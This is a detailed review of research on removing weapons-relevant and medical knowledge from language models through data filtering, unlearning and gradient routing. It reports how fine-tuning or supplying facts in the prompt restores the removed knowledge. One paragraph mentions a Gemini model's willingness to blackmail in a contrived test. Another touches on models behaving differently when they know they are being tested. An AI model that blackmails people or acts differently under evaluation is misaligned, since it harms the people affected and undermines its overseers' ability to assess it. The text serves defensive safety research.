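Li and colleagues wanted to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, consists of four-option questions about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. The work cost over $200,000. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, 1,273 of them on biology.

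A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### Representation misdirection

The same project produced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The developer needs a "forget" set of texts on the hazardous topic and a "retain" set of ordinary texts. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) writes the objective as a sum of two losses:

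minimise L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average over forget texts of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain texts of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's activation vector at token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's vector at the same token. The fixed vector u has length 1 and a random direction, c sets how far the method pushes the activations, and α sets the weight of the second loss. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that adjusts c to the size of the activations on the forget texts.

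Suppose a layer has two activations, and a token in a hazardous text produces (3, 4). If u = (0.6, −0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, −8) and the forget loss is 3² + 12² = 153. The retain loss starts at zero because the model has not yet changed, and it rises if training also moves the activations for harmless tokens. To keep both losses low, training has to move the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point and leave those for other tokens where they were.

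In practice, RMU makes the model very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the model's activations become distorted for every later token. But neither of RMU's losses measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. RMU also changes only some of the lower layers, so the other layers keep whatever they had learned.

Li and colleagues reported that an early version of the method greatly reduced WMDP scores while mostly preserving general knowledge, and that neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts could recover the lost answers. They intended it for closed models, whose weights users can't access. A company could apply unlearning after customers had fine-tuned a model and before serving it, which would also remove any hazardous knowledge added by the fine-tuning. Approved researchers could still use the original model.

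The protection is much weaker if outsiders can train the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make open models resist tampering and concludes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (each step being one update of the weights on one batch of text) consistently undo them. *DETER* (2026), the source of one of the suppression methods in the next case, adds that stronger fine-tuning has substantially reduced the durability that earlier papers reported. This is probably because fine-tuning tends to add a thin layer of new behaviour on top of old abilities. The bilingual model in the first section fits this explanation, since it relearned Korean quickly after training to imitate an English-only model.

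### Deep Ignorance: a two-stage filter

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the alternative of never teaching the material. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers in the WMDP forget set. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms. About 91% of documents pass at this point, at almost no cost.
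2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates the probability that each contains the targeted knowledge. The filter deletes a document if the estimate for any part of it exceeds about 1%.

The researchers trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Almost all the expert labels were on scientific papers, so they also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and news-style articles, and label some ordinary web pages. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

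The researchers' "strong" filter skipped the second stage on both datasets and deleted every document the word search flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main pretraining data and 9.36% from the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. Their "weak" filter did the same to the main data but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed 4.96%.

Much of what the word search deleted was probably harmless. On a labelled test set, the search caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. When the researchers used the classifier on the main data and raised its cut-off from about 1% to 50%, it deleted only 0.94% of documents. They chose to delete too much because a missed document could teach the model what they wanted to withhold.

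They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach that total. Only the data differed, so any score difference larger than the normal variation between training runs must come from the filter.

### What the filtered models knew

The WMDP biology questions have a spurious feature of their own. Always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy, and three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also built a second test that gives the model each answer separately, without the other options, and counts the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as its choice.

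| Training data | Biology, options shown | Biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests, so the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were visible, and 84% of it when they were not. Some of the remaining accuracy on the test with visible options may come from clues in the options that were still there after the easiest questions were removed. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised both the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the low scores.

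Filtering barely reduced general ability. The higher averages in the last two rows come mostly from a single test of predicting a passage's last word. Scores on that test varied widely between models, so the averages are not good evidence that filtering helps.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on its own pretraining data, filtering for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. At the filtering cut-off they chose, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general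 knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology.

On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters removed 42% and 46% of the advantage over guessing on the full set of biology questions. In both their experiments and Anthropic's, filtering removed a substantial part of the targeted knowledge with little loss of other abilities, though Anthropic's models had less of that knowledge to begin with.

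Anthropic's experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. A large language model with written instructions was best at identifying hazardous text in synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus. But when Chen and colleagues added the larger model as a second step, the combined filter slightly increased performance on the hazardous questions. They suggest that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones used to compare the classifiers.

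### Fine-tuning the filtered models

To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the biology papers from the WMDP forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. No earlier study they found had used as many steps against this kind of defence. The filtered models' scores rose but remained noticeably below the unfiltered model's.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, choosing it over RMU because an earlier benchmark had found it the most resistant to tampering. Like RMU, circuit breaking has one loss that preserves activations on harmless text and another that disrupts them on hazardous text, but it pushes hazardous activations to a right angle from their original direction rather than towards a fixed random vector. Some versions also used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during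 training to provoke the unwanted answers and teaches the model to withstand the disturbance.

Before any fine-tuning, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave lower scores on the biology questions with visible options, and filtering gave lower scores when the answers were scored separately. Filtering held up clearly better under fine-tuning. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little training on the biology papers. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles also broke its protection, but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own documents might therefore remove the protection without noticing.

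EleutherAI describes the filtered models as tamper-resistant, not tamper-proof, and doesn't expect them to withstand unlimited training on good data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be obtaining the data, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce. They did not measure how much effort a more dangerous dataset would take to produce.

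The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another, and mixed these documents into the last stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly on the questions with visible options, but on the other tests the documents raised scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the answers.

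### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asking models the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering therefore offers little protection when a model can search for the missing information, although a person could often find that information without the model's help.

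Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the topic wherever the facts come from, so the two methods complement each other. Filtered models with circuit breaking added did best overall across the researchers' tests, and they also resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples, which models with filtering alone did not. But no model, including those with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

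A filtered model's ability to use supplied facts may be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a specialist database only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering behaviour

Filtering has worked less well for preventing harmful behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models pretrained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents and are hard to reconstruct without them, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without specialised knowledge.

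Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found the same difficulty in the example answers used to fine-tune a language model. They studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts and their answers did not remove these traits, but having a different model write the answers did. The traits came largely from the model that wrote the data, as with the preferences hidden in number lists.

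### Missing information and the speed of relearning

Deep Ignorance seems to support the simple explanation that the filtered models relearned slowly because the information was gone, while the circuit-broken one relearned quickly because the information was only hidden. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the first half of this explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proving that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning.

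The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. Complete filtering reduces the mutual information between a model's weights and the deleted data to zero. Ideal unlearning would do the same for the mutual information between the model's activations and the right answers. Rosati and colleagues construct a model for which both quantities are zero but which relearns the task in one step.

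In their example, the input X is +1 or −1, the right answer equals X, and the model outputs a × X. The model starts with a = 0, so it always outputs 0, which contains no information about the answer. The squared-error loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes every answer right.

A second example shows that equally uninformative models can relearn at very different speeds. A model that outputs a × b × X gives 0 whether a = 0 and b = 1 or both weights are 0. In the first case, one training step again makes every answer right. In the second, the slope is zero for both weights, so gradient descent never changes them. A language model that has never read about a topic may still have learned enough from neighbouring subjects to pick it up quickly.

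The theorem rules out a guarantee based on missing information alone, but does not show that filtered models usually relearn quickly. Rosati and colleagues therefore tested the released Deep Ignorance models, and found that the measured advantage of filtering depended on how the weights were represented. They suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account. This suggestion goes further than their evidence, because their training runs were far shorter than the 10,000-step tests, and they limit their detailed conclusion to those runs. They also did not test the circuit-broken models, so their results do not challenge filtering's lead over circuit breaking. They accept that both filtering and unlearning can be useful.

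O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. EleutherAI had invited other researchers to look for cases where the filtered models were less resistant than in its own tests.

In another study from October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found that filtering was not durable in a different kind of model. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins while largely preserving their performance on others, and the effect grew with model size. But a modest amount of further training on the missing kinds of protein restored the lost performance, even in the largest models.

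The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish their weights. Filtered knowledge may be harder to restore in language models than in protein models, but a developer who relies on that would need to test whether someone who already has relevant data could restore it in their particular model.

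## Medical and biological knowledge: token filtering, routing and suppression during pretraining

Developers can keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data or by changing how pretraining updates the weights. To compare these approaches, researchers use medicine and general biology as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, since even small models learn a measurable amount about both. They mostly measure knowledge by the model's loss on held-out text. Successful removal raises the loss on the unwanted subject and leaves it unchanged on other subjects.

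Losses are hard to interpret, so several studies convert them into a compute ratio, which is the share of its training compute that an unfiltered model needs to match the treated model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the remedy removed nothing, while a ratio of 0.05 means the treated model predicts text on the subject no better than an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute.

### Filtering single tokens

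A document filter must keep or delete each page whole, even a page about water-saving agriculture that mentions salmonella in passing. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that works on single tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. In one version, loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the other, removal, the filter also replaces each medical token with an uninformative marker.

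They built the token classifier in three steps:

1. They took the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B and used Claude to pick out 600 that concern medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one feature was active, so that it covers the whole phrase "insert the catheter".
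3. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it infects people or computers.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50%. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering left the model better at biology than document filtering did.

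Both kinds of filter became more effective as models grew. In the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing tokens cut the compute ratio for medicine to about 1/7,000, while dropping documents cut it to about 1/30. This gap may overstate the practical difference, because token filtering acts directly on the predictions that the loss measures. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filter scored close to guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not change scores in other subjects.

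Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse. After being trained to refuse health questions, the model refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not.

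When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made token filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, so that the filter catches nearly all medical tokens along with many harmless ones. Large models can still learn other subjects from what is left, but the most aggressive filters made models worse at everything. The labels used to train the classifier can be fairly rough, since labelling whole sentences or documents instead of tokens made the filter only slightly worse.

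To test relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method from the previous case. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

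### Gradient routing

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. The developer sets aside some of the network's weights for the unwanted subject and deletes them after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which treats each example according to its label.

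| Label of the example | Set-aside parameters during prediction | Parameters that the example updates |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | Active | Only the set-aside ones |
| Other subject | Switched off | Only the others |
| None | Active | All |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the set-aside part. The third covers text that the classifier cannot label with confidence, which may include unwanted text it has missed. The original version of gradient routing blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other weights. SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then discards the ones it should not apply.

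Training on unlabelled text about the unwanted subject could store that knowledge in any of the model's weights. Supporters of routing expect the set-aside weights to learn most of it, an effect they call absorption. To see how this could happen, suppose a model's prediction of a medical fact is a + b, where a is an ordinary weight and b is a set-aside weight. Both start at 0, the correct value is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − a − b)². Each training step raises the weights it updates by half the remaining error. The data contain three documents labelled as medical and one medical document that the classifier missed.

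Filtering deletes the three marked documents, so the error is still 1 when the model reaches the missed one, and a rises from 0 to 0.5. Under routing, the marked documents train only b, which rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The remaining error is 0.125, so the missed document raises a and b by 0.0625 each. Once the developer deletes b, the model keeps 0.0625 of the fact, an eighth of what it keeps under filtering.

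The benefit depends on the order of the documents. If the missed document comes first, it raises both weights to 0.5, and no error is left for the marked documents to correct. Deleting b then leaves a weight of 0.5, the same as filtering. Real training mixes marked and missed documents throughout, so the benefit should lie between these two cases.

### What SGTM removed

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parameters set aside for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage into the rest of the network was therefore equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text, whereas a filter that missed the same text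 would have let all of it through. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

Gradient measurements partly support the idea of absorption. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the set-aside parameters much more than English text did. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates cannot fully explain the low leakage.

A second experiment used a real classifier's errors. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up about 4% of the text according to Wikipedia's topic labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives compute ratios.

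| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.04–0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04–0.05 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The filtered models scored above 1 on general knowledge because they trained on more general articles in place of the deleted ones. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but it also lost general knowledge equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. It kept much more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but less than the weak one.

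Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU, which unlearns after training, needed 13 million biology tokens, while the SGTM model needed 92 million, about seven times as many. SGTM had little or no advantage over filtering, since the strictly filtered model also needed 92 million and the weakly filtered one 85 million. The SGTM model may also have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match its general loss, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

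### Modules that trusted users can switch on

A company might want to keep the set-aside parameters and give vetted virologists the complete model. Standard SGTM suits this purpose badly because its compute ratio for biology was only 0.15 even before deletion. Relaxing the masking raised the ratio to 0.70, and it fell to 0.12 after deletion.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a version designed for such selective access. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the network. Text on virology, for example, passes through both the shared core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, so that the core learns less about the subject. General text updates the core, occasionally with a random module switched on, so that the core works with or without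 the modules. After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for each group of users.

In a test on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, GRAM performed almost the same as separate filtered models. Its compute ratio was 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.77 on topics whose module was off, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. The filtered models scored this high on unseen topics because children's stories share so much language. After brief fine-tuning on the missing topics, the ratios on those topics rose to 0.86 for GRAM and 0.87 for filtering. The ratio for MaxEnt, an unlearning method, rose from 0.84 to 0.98, so fine-tuning restored almost everything MaxEnt had removed.

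The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. GRAM again roughly matched filtering and needed one training run instead of five. Roland and colleagues did about as well with a simpler method, in which they trained a model on filtered data, froze it and added a LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM's modules worked better than the adapters when several were active at once. Virology performance stayed the same with all four modules switched on, whereas combining the adapters made the model worse on every subject.

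GRAM's advantage was clearest when the researchers removed half of the labels from the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. The filter and the LoRA method treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active. With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for each of the other methods. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The researchers had to make the modules much smaller to get good results in this test, so a developer might need to know roughly how complete the labels are before choosing a design.

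Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all removed knowledge more effectively, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger models still predicted text on the removed subjects better than the smaller ones did. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied GRAM to its production models, and Roland and colleagues do not yet know how to instruction-tune a GRAM model. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that gives each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own combination of removable neurons.

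### DETER: training against the subject

Filtering leaves a model untrained on a subject, but it does nothing to make the subject harder to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi use some of the deleted documents for that purpose. Their method trains normally on filtered web pages and, after every 50 steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In outline:

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × ∇ℓ(retained text)

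suppression step: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇ℓ(medical text)

Here θ is the weights, η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and c sets the suppression strength. The extra steps add about 2% to training compute.

For ordinary training, the filter removes the 20% of text that a classifier rates as most medical. This catches 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the documents it removes are not medical. Suppression uses only the top 5%, where 94% of documents are medical, because training against a non-medical document would damage knowledge the developer wants to keep.

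The optimiser, the algorithm that applies the updates, normally keeps running averages of past gradients. DETER keeps separate averages for the two kinds of step. When both kinds shared averages, the model's loss on medical text was even higher at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing averages also damaged the model's knowledge of biology far more than keeping them separate did.

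The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers applied RMU to the filtered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
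| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone and 14 times as many as filtering followed by RMU. Its loss on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, while the loss for both token filtering and RMU was 0.06 higher.

The advantage is smaller on medical questions. After 16 million tokens of fine-tuning, the DETER model predicted the correct answers about as well as the model trained with token filtering, though still less well than the one trained with document filtering. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run.

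DETER depends on the classifier in two ways. Medical documents the filter misses stay in the ordinary training data, and suppression counteracts them only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses. Harmless documents the classifier wrongly rates as highly medical do more damage than under plain filtering, because the model trains against them. The researchers did not vary the classifier's quality or compare DETER with SGTM.

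### Why the relearning figures differ so widely

DETER's 2.09 million tokens and Deep Ignorance's 300 million measure different things. The first is the point at which the model caught up with an unfiltered one, while the second is the length of the longest test, which ended before the filtered models had caught up. The Deep Ignorance models were also almost seven times as large as DETER's largest, had trained on more than 25 times as many tokens, and had to answer questions about hazardous biology instead of predicting medical papers.

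A model can predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model without having the same medical knowledge. When fine-tuning brought the filtered 521-million-parameter model in the DETER study to that level, its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was no lower than before. It had probably learned the papers' style and common vocabulary first. Matching the unfiltered model on medical questions would have required much more fine-tuning.

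The same remedy gives very different figures in different studies. Weak filtering in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model lasted for 85 million tokens, while document filtering in a DETER model of similar size lasted for 0.12 million. Only comparisons within a study are meaningful, and even those depend on the set-up. Token filtering seems much less effective relative to RMU in the DETER study than in Rathi and Radford's, probably because the DETER study applied RMU to an already filtered model.

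### Routing or filtering

Part of the case for routing is that text is hard to label accurately. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, argues that a capable model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled text if they help it predict that text. With routing, the model can use the set-aside parameters for those facts and need not store them again elsewhere, provided that the set-aside part is large enough. Nardo also points out that filtering would take a separate training run for every combination of permitted subjects, and that routing would let researchers partly switch off a subject to study its effect on the model's behaviour. For example, they could remove what a model knows about its own safety tests and check whether it behaves differently.

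A commenter on Nardo's article objected that the error signal passes back through the set-aside weights, so earlier layers may learn the same facts. The commenter gave a probability of around 63% that the network would still learn significantly more than under filtering. Later experiments suggest that this leakage does occur but can be controlled. In GRAM's test on children's stories, the compute ratio for switched-off topics was 0.69 when text on those topics never updated the shared weights, and 0.89 when it always did. Blocking those updates also lowered the ratio for switched-on topics from 1.04 to 0.88. SGTM blocks these updates for all labelled text, and its low leakage in the Spanish experiment suggests that unlabelled text does limited harm.

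The evidence on missing labels is less complete. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, so the virology module still trained on labelled examples from every part of the subject. A real classifier might miss a whole branch, and the module might then absorb little of it. The Wikipedia experiment had natural labelling errors and still slightly favoured SGTM, but all three methods had removed at least 95% of the biology as measured by compute ratio, so they could not differ much on that measure.

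Filtering requires no change to the network or the training algorithm. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM, by contrast, would take significant effort to implement and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Developers can also compensate for an imperfect classifier by filtering more aggressively, as Rathi and Radford did. Their token filter and routing both address the problem of unwanted passages inside harmless documents, but no study appears to have compared the two on the same model. Neither method protects against someone who supplies the missing facts in a prompt.

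Routing therefore has little advantage over filtering for a developer who wants a single restricted model and has reliable labels. It is more attractive when many labels are missing. To give different users different abilities, adding LoRA adapters to a filtered model works about as well as GRAM when the labels are complete and each user needs only one sensitive subject.
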